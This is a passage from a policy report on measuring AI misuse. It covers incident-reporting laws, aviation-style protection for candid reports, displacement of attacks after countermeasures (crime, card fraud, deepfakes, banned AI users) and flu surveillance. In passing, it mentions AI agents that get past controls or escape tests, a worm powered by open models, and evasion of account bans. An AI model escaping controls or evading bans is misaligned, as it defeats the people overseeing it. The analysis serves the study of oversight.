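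Reporting rules are harder to apply to smaller and open-weight models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to defining the duty to report by computing power, because it reveals little about what an agent can do with its tools. They mention a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Under the May version of the Illinois law, a developer is not responsible for a version that an unaffiliated person modifies, and that person has to report only if the modified model itself meets the computing threshold. There might therefore be nobody who has to report an incident caused by a modified copy.

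### What only the developers know

Even a perfect incident-reporting law would leave out most of the data needed to calculate rates. For hosted models, developers hold four kinds that outsiders can't collect:

- Exposure by model version, such as how many conversations or agent tasks each version handled.
- Conversation logs, which show what the model actually replied and what the user had asked.
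- Blocked misuse, which is some of the only evidence of how often attackers try and fail.
- Internal incidents during training, testing and employees' own use, which outsiders may never notice.

California requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Normally every three months, they send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. None of these documents has to include data on how much people use the model.

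Companies publish some of the rest by choice, such as the OpenAI figures that Mengesha and colleagues used for their chatbot estimate. OpenAI also published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let an outside organization investigate. Anthropic published its own study of similar breaches. These disclosures are useful, but the company chooses the period, the test and the definition, and it can stop publishing when the numbers get worse.

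Developers' own records are incomplete too. Developers run automatic filters during conversations and slower checks afterwards, but these can miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Some harm happens after the conversation ends, for example when someone follows bad medical advice. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of open-weight models often can't observe incidents because the models run on other people's computers.

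The case for disclosure is strongest for data on how much each version is used. A company could publish a rounded monthly count without revealing anything about a particular user. Competitors would learn which versions were popular, but that seems a small harm compared with being unable to tell whether a new version is safer than the last. Counts of blocked requests would also pose little privacy risk, but they are harder to interpret, because a rise could mean more attacks, a stricter filter, or one person trying the same thing a thousand times. Companies would also have to keep the categories of blocked requests broad, so that attackers couldn't use the counts to work out which methods get through.

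Conversation logs should mostly stay private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names doesn't reliably hide who they are. Researchers could instead ask the company to count the conversations relevant to their question and have an independent auditor check the count, while the logs stay with the company.

### Weighing GovAI's proposals

The first two of GovAI's seven recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover internal use in principle, since their forms include questions about it, so their high reporting threshold is the bigger gap. But requiring reports of every near miss could overwhelm both developers and regulators. Automatic monitors already produce more alerts than staff can easily check, and most of them aren't serious. One workable threshold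 would be to require a report when an agent gets past a control and reaches a real system outside its assigned task. That would probably have covered the visa applications and all three delay cases, but not an attempt that a filter stopped.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The main objection is security, because investigators may need to see unreleased models, logs and the exact weakness that an agent exploited. The Illinois amendment lets companies make their yearly safety auditors work on company premises and restrict what the auditors copy. The same conditions could apply to investigators.

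Two more recommendations would help investigators reconstruct events. One is to develop more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, which would help a police force that receives a strange tip. An identifier could also expose the person using the agent, so it would be safer to identify the company first and the user only through a legal process. The other is to specify what data developers must preserve. Keeping customers' conversations for years would conflict with privacy, but keeping data from test runs would do so much less because they usually involve no customers. Developers should be able to keep all agent logs from tests fairly easily.

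The last recommendation would make developers plan how to fix failures, check whether they fixed them, and share the lessons across the industry. Full technical details could help attackers before the fix is in place, so some delay in sharing them is reasonable. The reason for delay mostly disappears once a company has fixed a hosted model, though it can persist for open-weight models.

The remaining proposal, a trial of "safe harbor" protection for candid early reports, is meant to address liability. As Hoefer notes, a good report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a prosecutor or someone suing the company would also want to know. The state exemptions from public-records law stop a journalist from requesting the report, but the reporting rules do not bar officials from using it to impose a penalty. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some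 actors a reason to avoid reporting.

### How aviation protects candid reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding about their approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such events, but many were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

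A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call with questions before they remove the identifying details and return the slip with the reporter's name. The FAA's rules bar it from using the report for enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still find the pilot at fault. But it normally waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

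The protection therefore covers only the report, not the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from using a promptly filed report against the company, while still letting courts obtain the logs and victims sue. It should not protect a misleading report like Cruise's. Computer-crime law may be of little help to victims, because the main US statute requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intent would count when an AI agent acts by itself.

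Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They classify them by seven features:

- the policy goal
- who reports and who receives the reports
- the type of incident
- how close the event came to harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens afterwards

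One paper found that few systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible, because fines discourage the frank reporting that learning depends on. It suggests running a separate system for each goal.

The state laws don't separate reporting for learning from reporting for enforcement well. Illinois sends each report to the Attorney General as well as to the emergency agency. In New York, reports go to the office that implements the law, which has to consider passing them on to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties. California's emergency office is closer to a neutral recipient, but the reports it receives can also go to other authorities. Compulsory reporting with penalties makes sense for the worst incidents, since a company shouldn't be able to choose whether to disclose a death. For less serious events, a neutral body with no power to fine would probably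 receive franker reports.

An AI incident reporting system would also be better if it took reports from individuals as well as companies. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes, for groups that include pilots, flight attendants, technicians and airport staff, and they cite an estimate that FAA systems capture 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Voluntary reporting can therefore be quite complete, though it presumably helps that nobody is blamed for these collisions. An engineer who reports that an agent has escaped from a test has more to lose, and so does the employer. A pilot mainly needs protection for a licence, while an AI company also worries about lawsuits, customers and its share price, so copying the aviation rules would remove only part of the incentive to stay silent.

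NASA also warns that its reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report. A similar channel for AI could alert other developers to a hazard, but it couldn't supply incident rates.

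## What happens when attackers adapt to countermeasures?

A warning about the ridge that the TWA airliner hit in 1974 stays correct no matter how many pilots read it, because the ridge doesn't move. Warnings about fraud go out of date faster because fraudsters read them too. Once banks teach customers to distrust a certain kind of phone call, the callers have a reason to change their story.

Most road hazards don't adapt to countermeasures. Trees stay where they are when engineers put a guard rail in front of them, and although some drivers take more risks in safer cars, hardly any are trying to crash. Engineers can therefore use last year's crashes to estimate how many a guard rail will make less severe. Attackers, however, look at the defences before deciding where and how to strike, so the rate of attacks under one defence may not hold under the next. The economist Robert Lucas made a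 similar point about economic policy in 1976, arguing that patterns measured under one policy can break down under another because people change their behaviour when the rules change.

### Where the attacks go

Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to another target, method, place or time after a countermeasure. Suppose a gang phones pensioners in Leeds and pretends to be their bank. After the bank starts warning its customers, the gang could:

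- choose another target, such as small businesses
- change its method, for example by sending text messages
- move to another place and phone pensioners in Hull
- pick another time, such as weekends, when fewer bank staff are on duty.

Criminologists also describe offender displacement, in which police arrest one gang and another starts targeting the same victims. Some count a change in the type of crime, such as from burglary to shoplifting, as displacement too. They call the displacement benign if the new crime does less harm than the old one.

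Protection can also spread to targets that a countermeasure doesn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may overestimate how far the protection reaches, or decide that finding an unprotected target is too much trouble. In 1998 Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, and overall car theft fell in cities where it became common. In Mexico, by contrast, thieves could tell which new Ford models carried the device. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found in 2013 that thefts of those models fell by about half in the states with Lojack, but some thefts moved to other states.

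### When the record misses the move

Suppose a company records 100 attacks a month, introduces a defence, and then records 20 a month. The defence blocks 80 attacks a month, but 48 of those move to a channel that nobody records. The company now faces 68 attacks a month, a fall of 32 percent, but its records show a fall of 80 percent.

If the recorded fall in attacks is *r* and a share *d* of the blocked attacks moves to unrecorded channels, the true fall is *r*(1 − *d*). Here *r* is 0.8 and *d* is 48/80, or 0.6, so the true fall is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, or 32 percent. The record would show the same 80 percent fall whether none of the blocked attacks had moved (*d* = 0) or all of them had and the total had not fallen (*d* = 1). More data from the recorded channel would make the 80 percent estimate more precise but no closer to 32 percent.

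The calculation also treats all attacks as equally harmful. Total damage would rise by 16 percent if each of the 48 displaced attacks did twice the usual damage, and fall by 68 percent if each did a quarter of the usual damage.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Displacement is easier to measure when analysts can guess where crime would go. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced a measure for crime that moves between places, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). It uses crime counts from a protected area (A), the area around it (B), and a comparison area (C) that is too far away for the countermeasure to affect:

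WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The subscript 0 means before the countermeasure and 1 means after it. Dividing by C allows for changes that would have happened anyway. The counts in this example are invented:

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected from the trend in C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, protected | 200 | 120 | 180 | −60 |
| B, surrounding | 300 | 285 | 270 | +15 |
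| C, comparison | 500 | 450 | | |

Some crime moved into the surrounding area, even though the total there fell by 15 to 285. Crime in the comparison area fell by 10 percent, and the same trend would have left the surrounding area with 270 crimes. The ratio B/C rose from 0.600 to 0.633, while A/C fell from 0.400 to 0.267. The WDQ is 0.033/(−0.133), or −0.25, which means that displacement cancelled a quarter of the gain.

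A WDQ of −1 would mean that displacement cancelled the whole gain, and a WDQ below −1 would mean that the countermeasure made things worse overall. A positive WDQ indicates a diffusion of benefits. These readings apply only if crime in the protected area fell relative to the comparison area. If the relative change was tiny, the result is meaningless because the calculation divides by almost zero.

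Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, also reports that analysts cannot calculate confidence intervals for the WDQ. The paper offers a replacement, the weighted displacement difference, which adds up the changes instead of dividing them. It requires separate comparison areas for the protected area and the surrounding area. Suppose C consists of one part matched to the protected area, where crime fell from 200 to 180, and another matched to the surrounding area, where it fell from 300 to 270. The weighted displacement difference is then (−80 + 20) + (−15 + 30), or 45 fewer crimes.

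If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts, or about 43, and the 95 percent interval runs from 129 fewer crimes to 39 more. Taken alone, the protected area's drop of 60 crimes is statistically significant, with an interval from 8 to 112 fewer. But the interval for the surrounding area runs from 52 fewer crimes to 82 more. Even with more than a thousand recorded crimes from that area and its comparison area, an analyst couldn't tell whether the benefits had spread or displacement had cancelled them out.

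Choosing the wrong comparison area can make displacement look like success. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Consider geographical and temporal displacement*, crime falls from 100 to 75 in a treated area and rises from 100 to 110 in a neighbouring one. An analyst who treats the neighbouring area's rise as the normal trend concludes that the response prevented 35 crimes. If the ten extra crimes had moved there from the treated area, the real reduction would be 15.

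### How often does crime move?

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or less rewarding to commit, for instance with better locks. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check for side effects, and these provided 574 observations. Displacement, in which crime shifts to other places, times, targets or methods, appeared in 26 percent of the observations. Diffusion, in which crime also falls beyond what the measure targeted, appeared in 27 percent. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime the measure achieved, although only 13 studies had enough data to compare the two.

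The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, warns against treating these percentages as exact probabilities. The reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support a firm conclusion. Researchers also looked mostly at nearby places. Only 5 percent of the studies checked whether crime had moved to another time, and 14 percent of the observations concerned shifts to other targets.

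Other research has also found little displacement of crime. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* examined the New Deal for Communities, a programme to regenerate deprived English neighbourhoods. It found virtually no displacement around them and fairly widespread benefits in neighbouring areas. There are exceptions. For example, Eric Piza and Brian O'Hara found that crime moved to other places and times in response to a foot-patrol operation in Newark, New Jersey.

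Blocking a crime often displaces only some of it, because an offender's next-best option may not be worth the trouble. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43 percent said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Drug dealers in another study said moving would take them into areas controlled by rivals. An online fraudster who loses access to one chatbot can switch to another much more easily, so the low rates of displacement for burglary may not apply.

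### Metal detectors and hijackers

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. In 1993, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined the effect on terrorism, using quarterly counts of different kinds of attack from 1968 to 1988. They estimated which kinds became more or less common when a countermeasure began, using a model in which the number of each kind could depend on earlier numbers of the others. Hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger security at US embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of officials outside them.

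The metal detectors may not be the only reason hijackings fell. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been flying to Cuba. Other attacks might also have increased for political reasons. Enders and Sandler provide good evidence that terrorists substitute one method for another, but their counts don't show whether people were safer overall, because a hijacking and an assassination do different amounts of harm.

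### Card fraud after the chip

British banks introduced cards with chips and PINs between 2003 and 2006. A thief could no longer easily use a stolen card in a British shop, or a fake one made by copying the magnetic stripe. But the chip did nothing to protect purchases by phone or online, and a copied stripe still worked in countries without chip readers. APACS, the British payments industry's trade body, published these losses, rounded here to the nearest million pounds:

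| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost, stolen or intercepted cards | 187 | 84 | 64 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 99 | 170 |
| Remote purchases | 151 | 213 | 328 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 32 | 47 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 427 | 610 |

From 2004 to 2006, losses in the first two rows fell by £134 million, while losses from remote purchases rose by £62 million. If that whole rise came from fraudsters switching methods, it offset a little under half of the gain. By 2008 total losses were higher than before the chip was introduced. Counterfeiting had risen again, largely because criminals were using copied cards abroad, where fraud on British cards rose from £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008.

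Some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened anyway because people were buying more online. APACS reported that online spending grew almost twelvefold between 2000 and 2008, while losses from remote purchases grew 4.5-fold. The chip therefore probably prevented a substantial amount of fraud, though less than the figures for lost and stolen cards suggest. Analysts could see fraud shift from one type to another only because banks recorded losses for all the main types.

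### A long series on deepfakes

Nobody keeps such accounts for the misuse of AI. The nearest substitute is a series of 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, which Abraham and colleagues built from the AI Incident Database. The series has 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards.

The researchers estimated how many incidents to expect each month, based on their index of GitHub stars, Google searches for "deepfake", and a trend over time. They compared the actual number with the expected one and used an algorithm to divide the results into periods with different averages. The algorithm placed the main break in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The average stayed above its earlier level for the next 43 months, and the researchers concluded that deepfake harm had become permanently established.

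Recorded incidents clearly increased, but the rest of this conclusion is much less certain. The index of stars for downloadable programs is a very indirect measure of attempted fraud, and it leaves out commercial apps. The March 2022 date for the break is also uncertain. The researchers assumed that stars lose half their value in 24 months. When they repeated the analysis to check that assumption, they got a main break in September 2021 using 24 months again, and in February 2022 using either 6 or 12 months. Abraham and colleagues link the break to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared in 2023, too late to have caused it.

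Whether the data show a recovery also depends on the algorithm's settings. With a lower penalty for adding periods, it found five periods instead of three. The last, from February 2025, had an adjusted level close to the long-run average even though recorded incidents reached their highest rate, 13.2 a month. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean the risk had declined, or just that the number of stars had grown faster than incidents. Their forecasts for the following year ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month, depending on the model.

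They also compared the adjusted level before and after 22 laws, company policies and other initiatives. The level fell by a large, statistically significant amount after a TikTok policy in August 2020. The EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by 28 countries and the EU, had no significant effect. The researchers infer that measures work when a platform can enforce them, and fail when they can't reach anonymous users of downloaded software.

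That explanation is plausible, but these tests provide little support for it. They compared the three months before each event with the three months after, and in 2020 three months contained about one recorded incident on average. The same method gives a significant increase after a Facebook contest to build better deepfake detectors, almost the same size as the fall in the TikTok test. Chance seems a more likely explanation for both. The EU result isn't informative either, because the test used the date the Act entered into force, before its main duties applied.

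The series can't show displacement because it doesn't follow offenders from one tool or country to another. In Atherton's list for February to April 2026, scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media were the largest group, with 22 of 109 new records. They include fake endorsements by well-known people in Croatia in 2023 and 2024, Bulgaria in 2024 and Albania in 2025. These dates aren't good evidence that this type of scam moved across the region, because Atherton had been searching Balkan media for cases the database had missed, and earlier scams in Albania may still be missing from it.

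### Why the trend in attacks is so hard to classify

Mengesha and colleagues tried to compare harm with exposure for two kinds of deliberate attack but could not draw a conclusion about either. For cyberattacks, they asked how many large financial companies that faced AI-enabled attacks suffered a data breach. In Verizon's yearly reports on security incidents, confirmed breaches in the financial sector rose 40 percent from one year to the next, from 927 to 1,300. But among companies known to have at least 1,000 employees, breaches fell from 117 to 50. The fall probably reflects a change in which organizations contributed data, and most of the sector's breaches involved companies of unknown size.

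Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include every failed attack. Successful breaches made up about 87 percent of the recorded incidents at large financial companies in the first year and about 96 percent in the second. Companies probably deal with most failed attacks themselves and never report them to Verizon's sources. The sources also didn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

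Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud, including deepfake scams, rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. There is no comparable figure for 2024, because the FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. The 2025 figure may miss deepfake scams whose victims did not know that a video was fake.

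Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8 percent of fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organization. A rise in that share to 7.3 percent would explain the whole increase in complaints. Mengesha and colleagues thought that scam attempts were probably growing faster than losses, which would mean each attempt had become less successful. But they left the trend unclassified because the evidence on attempts came mostly from security companies that counted different things, such as calls to contact centres and face-swap attacks.

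They could have used a simpler denominator, the roughly 249 million American adults who use the internet. But that number hardly changes, and a person who receives one fraudulent message a year counts the same as someone who receives a hundred. In a third case, fraud with cloned voices, they did use this kind of denominator to reach a classification, but called it "rather weak". Abstaining from a classification seems better when a convenient figure leaves out most of what attackers do.

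### Users who return after a ban

AI developers can see some displacement that incident databases miss. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. According to Anthropic, services that resold access to Claude replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one service ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. The number of bans would be a poor measure of success here, because many of them could fall on the same user returning with new accounts.

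Some users turn to other tools. OpenAI reported the same month that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit reports about the operation, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI had also found in 2025 that some of the groups it banned used several companies' models.

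Such cases prove that displacement happens, but not what share of banned users switch. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they usually can't tell whether someone who disappears has given up or gone to a competitor. Mengesha and colleagues cite Verizon's analysis of 793 malicious users Anthropic caught breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. Half of them had sought help with about 15 or more hacking techniques. The analysis covers their use of Claude but not what they did afterward.

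Comparisons between companies, like those between neighbouring streets, can mislead because offenders may move from one to the other. If one developer bans 1,000 users and 400 move to a rival, misuse falls at the first company and rises at the second, so comparing the two overstates how much misuse the ban prevented. The ban may still have helped if the rival's model is less capable, which is called benign displacement.

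### Data that could reveal displacement

Victim surveys ask people what happened to them, whichever model or platform the attacker used, and they include people who never complained to anyone. But they need large samples. If 1 percent of adults lose money to an investment scam each year, detecting a 20 percent fall from one year to the next with 80 percent power would take about 35,000 interviews each year, including about 350 victims in the first. Some national crime surveys are roughly that large, so adding questions to them would be cheaper than starting a new survey. The results would still miss victims who don't realize they were deceived.

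Displacement can be seen in total losses when the total covers every channel, as it almost did for British card fraud. If losses from cloned voices fell by £50 million after a new safeguard but losses from all impersonation scams stayed the same, fraudsters would probably have switched methods. Banks can report the total even if they don't know whether AI played a part. For harms without a financial loss, such as sexual deepfakes, the total would have to come from surveys.

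Cross-provider records could show where banned users go. Developers could send coded identifiers of banned accounts to an independent body, which would count how many reappeared at other companies and publish only the totals. The records should be used only for counting, because otherwise a person banned by mistake could lose access to every service at once. If 300 of 1,000 banned users reappeared, displacement would be at least 30 percent, because the count would miss users who returned with new identities. It would also miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model on a private computer. If fewer banned users reappeared, researchers would need surveys and figures for total losses to tell whether users had stopped or had moved to open-weight models.

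## How does disease surveillance keep up with evolving pathogens?

Influenza viruses also get past defences, though without anyone directing them. They mutate as they multiply, and mutants that people's antibodies recognize poorly can infect more people. Virologists call this gradual change antigenic drift. Because it makes vaccines outdated, health agencies track the virus all year and regularly update the vaccine strains.

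### From a swab to a vaccine

Most people with flu never get tested, so counts of positive tests depend on who sees a doctor and whom the doctor tests. Sentinel surveillance reduces this problem by using a fixed group of clinics that choose which patients to test by rule. *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K Activity in Australia in 2025* (Chilver, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network. Each week, each practice swabs the first three patients aged 5 to 64 with a flu-like illness and, where practical, all such patients who are younger or older. In 2025 the network swabbed 3,185 people, of whom 666 had influenza. The sample was tiny compared with the more than 500,000 confirmed cases Australia recorded that year, but a burst of publicity about flu would have affected the sample much less than the national count.

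Laboratories then sequence the viruses, which means reading their genetic code, and sort them into families called clades and subclades. In 2025 the important new one was subclade K of H3N2, one of the two influenza A subtypes that circulate among people. In England, K made up none of the 91 H3N2 viruses sequenced from early March to mid-May, 2 of the 11 sequenced over the summer, and 156 of the 179 sequenced from late August to October (Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues, 2025, *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025*).

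If a flu strain appears in none of 91 sequenced samples, it could still account for about 3 percent of cases, by the rule of three. If it appears in 2 of 11, its share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent. Sequencing is therefore least informative in summer, when few people have flu and there are few samples to sequence, even though the next winter's strain may already be spreading.

A sequence shows that a virus has changed, but not how well existing antibodies work against it. To find out, laboratories infect a ferret with a known strain and collect its serum, the part of the blood that contains antibodies. Flu viruses make red blood cells clump, and antibodies that recognize the virus prevent this. Technicians dilute the serum in steps and record the highest dilution that still prevents clumping.

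The World Health Organization's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) includes serum test results from the organization's laboratory network. Serum against A/Croatia, the H3N2 strain chosen for egg-grown vaccines in 2025–26, worked against that strain when diluted 320-fold. The same serum failed against a K virus from Canberra even at a 40-fold dilution, a more than eightfold drop in recognition. Serum against a K strain worked at a 640-fold dilution on both that strain and the Canberra virus.

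WHO's advisers meet in February to choose flu vaccine strains for the northern winter and in September for the southern one. They review genetic and antigenic data, global flu activity, and tests of blood from vaccinated people (WHO, 2026). Manufacturers then need at least six months, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, an article from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service. Regulators work within the same period. After WHO chose strains on 27 February 2026, EMA's *EU recommendations for 2026/2027 seasonal flu vaccine composition* (2026) asked companies to apply for the change by 15 June. The virus has more than half a year to drift before the first injection, and about a year before the season ends.

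### Estimating effectiveness within the season

Researchers don't have to wait until spring to learn how well a vaccine works. They can use the test-negative design, which compares patients who test positive for flu with patients who have similar symptoms but test negative. These are Chilver and colleagues' figures for subclade K, without the few patients whose vaccination status was unknown:

| Patients with flu-like illness | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Odds of vaccination |
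|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for subclade K | 28 | 68 | 0.41 |
| Negative for influenza | 834 | 1,279 | 0.65 |

The odds ratio is 0.41/0.65, or 0.63. Effectiveness is one minus the odds ratio, so the vaccine seems to have cut the risk by 37 percent. This estimate is not adjusted for age or for the spread of K late in the year. When Chilver and colleagues matched patients by week of illness and adjusted for age and state, the estimate rose to 50 percent. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 9 to 73 percent, because there were so few cases.

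The patients without flu serve as a comparison group, as the passenger did in Evans's study of seat belts. They show how common vaccination is among people who go to the doctor with a fever and a cough, so researchers don't need to know how many people in the country were exposed to the virus. The method assumes that the flu vaccine does not change the risk of the other illnesses. Researchers usually exclude patients with COVID-19, because people who skip one vaccine often skip the other. Including them would lower the comparison group's vaccination rate and make the flu vaccine look less effective.

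### Two seasons with a poor match

WHO chose the strains for the northern hemisphere's 2014–15 flu vaccine in February 2014. In late March, US laboratories found the first few drifted H3N2 viruses, which later dominated the winter. The final US estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness against H3N2 was 6 percent (interval −5 to 17), so it may have given no protection against the main virus. Effectiveness against all influenza was 19 percent. In Britain, the estimate against all influenza was about 3 percent mid-season and 34 percent at the end. The two were consistent because the early estimate had a wide interval, but a minister who saw only that estimate could have concluded that vaccination was useless.

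Subclade K also appeared after the strains for its season had been chosen. Maloney, Reeves and colleagues say in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* that CDC first identified it in June 2025, while CDC's *Circulation of Drifted Influenza A(H3N2) Viruses Compared and Clinical Implications* (2025) gives August. On 26 September, WHO's advisers chose an H3N2 strain from J.2.4, the subclade from which K descends, for the southern winter of 2026 (*Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines*, 2025). They did not recommend a K strain until February 2026, for vaccines that people would receive that autumn, about 15 months after the June detection.

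Kirsebom and colleagues estimated that by early November vaccination in England was preventing 72 to 75 percent of emergency visits and hospital admissions for influenza A among children, and 32 to 39 percent among adults. These figures were typical for an H3N2 season, even though laboratory results there looked alarming. Ferret serum raised against the egg-grown vaccine strain was more than 32 times weaker against all ten K viruses tested than against the vaccine strain.

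Later estimates were lower, and for British adults they were no higher than the final figure for 2014–15. *Influenza in the UK, annual epidemiological report* (2026) reports whole-season effectiveness of 51 to 68 percent in children and 21 to 34 percent in adults. Some of the difference comes from including visits to family doctors, and protection may also have faded. In the United States, Maloney and colleagues found 38 to 41 percent effectiveness against outpatient visits for children and 22 to 34 percent for adults. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* found 23.5 percent.

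These estimates vary too much to rely on any one of them. One US network put effectiveness against H3N2 outpatient visits at 35 percent in children, while another put it at 2 percent, with an interval that included zero. But studies in several countries found that the vaccine gave some protection.

Ferrets were probably a poor guide because laboratory ferrets have usually been exposed to only one flu strain, whereas most adults have had several flu infections or vaccinations. In people, the antibodies that neutralize the virus were only 1.62 times weaker against K than against the vaccine virus, according to *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season*. Ferret tests are good at showing that two strains differ, but they can't predict how many vaccinated people will fall ill.

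### How fast is a variant spreading?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, case counts rose and fell with lockdowns and the supply of tests, which made it hard to see whether a new variant of SARS-CoV-2 spread faster than the old ones. The variant's share of samples is more useful, because doubling the amount of testing doubles the counts of all variants and leaves the share unchanged.

Let *p* be the variant's share of cases. Its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are the ratio of variant cases to all other cases. If the variant grows at a daily rate *r*₁ and the others at *r*₀, the odds change by a factor of e^((*r*₁ − *r*₀)*t*) after *t* days. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a straight line over time, with a slope of *r*₁ − *r*₀, the variant's growth advantage.

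If a variant's share rises from 10 to 50 percent in 28 days, its odds rise from 1/9 to 1. The log odds therefore grow by ln(9)/28, or 0.078, a day, and the odds grow by about 73 percent a week. If one infection leads to the next after about five days, each person with the variant infects e^(0.078 × 5), or about 1.5, times as many others as a person with another variant does. In 2021, Nicholas Davies and colleagues used several methods to estimate that the reproduction number of Alpha, a variant that spread from south-east England, was 43 to 90 percent higher than that of earlier variants.

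The same calculation gives a rough figure for K. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* (Hay, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that K's share rose from under 1 percent on 2 July 2025 to 94 percent in Europe on 13 December. That implies an advantage of at least 0.045 a day. At the paper's average of 3.6 days between one case and the next, each K case led to at least 17 percent more new cases than a case of the competing variants.

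A variant's rising share does not prove that it spreads more easily. In summer 2020, one SARS-CoV-2 variant spread across Europe largely because holidaymakers carried it home from Spain. A real growth advantage has several possible causes. Moderate escape from immunity, 10 percent higher transmissibility or an earlier start could each explain K's early rise, and Hay and colleagues could not tell from the case data which was responsible.

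A variant can replace others quickly without causing a bad season. K's peak growth was within the range of earlier severe seasons, and because the season started early, the Christmas school holidays helped to slow its spread. In England, deaths attributed to flu fell from an estimated 9,740 in the previous season to 3,798.

### Late reports and missing tests

The latest weeks of any surveillance record are incomplete. Nowcasting uses past reporting delays to estimate the current number of events, including those not yet reported. In an invented example, 40 percent of cases normally reach the health department within a week, 80 percent within two, and all within three.

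| Week of illness | Reported so far | Usual share reported by now | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks ago | 150 | 100% | 150 |
| Two weeks ago | 120 | 80% | 150 |
| Last week | 60 | 40% | 150 |

The outbreak appears to be collapsing in the raw reports, while the corrected figures show no change. The correction works only if reporting delays stay roughly the same. If laboratories were overwhelmed last week and passed on 30 percent of cases instead of 40, the true number would be 200.

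Nowcasts are most likely to fail when conditions are changing fastest. Sequencing takes time, so the CDC had to project the current shares of SARS-CoV-2 variants from older samples. It estimated that Omicron caused 73 percent of US infections in the week ending December 18, 2021, then revised the figure to 23 percent a week later. Omicron did take over soon afterwards, so the nowcast was right that Omicron was displacing other variants but put the takeover too early.

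Wastewater can show that a virus is spreading even when cases go untested, because infected people shed viral material into sewers whether or not they see a doctor. Wastewater data became more valuable when people switched to home tests or stopped testing, since no correction for delay can recover untested cases. Laboratories measure how much of this material reaches treatment plants and sequence it to see which variants are present. In San Diego, researchers found some variants in wastewater up to 14 days before they appeared in patients' samples.

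Rain dilutes wastewater, and people shed different amounts of a pathogen depending on the variant and their immunity, so its concentration does not convert neatly into a number of infections. Wastewater also can't show who was vaccinated or who became seriously ill, so it can't replace data from clinics.

### Can anyone predict the next strain?

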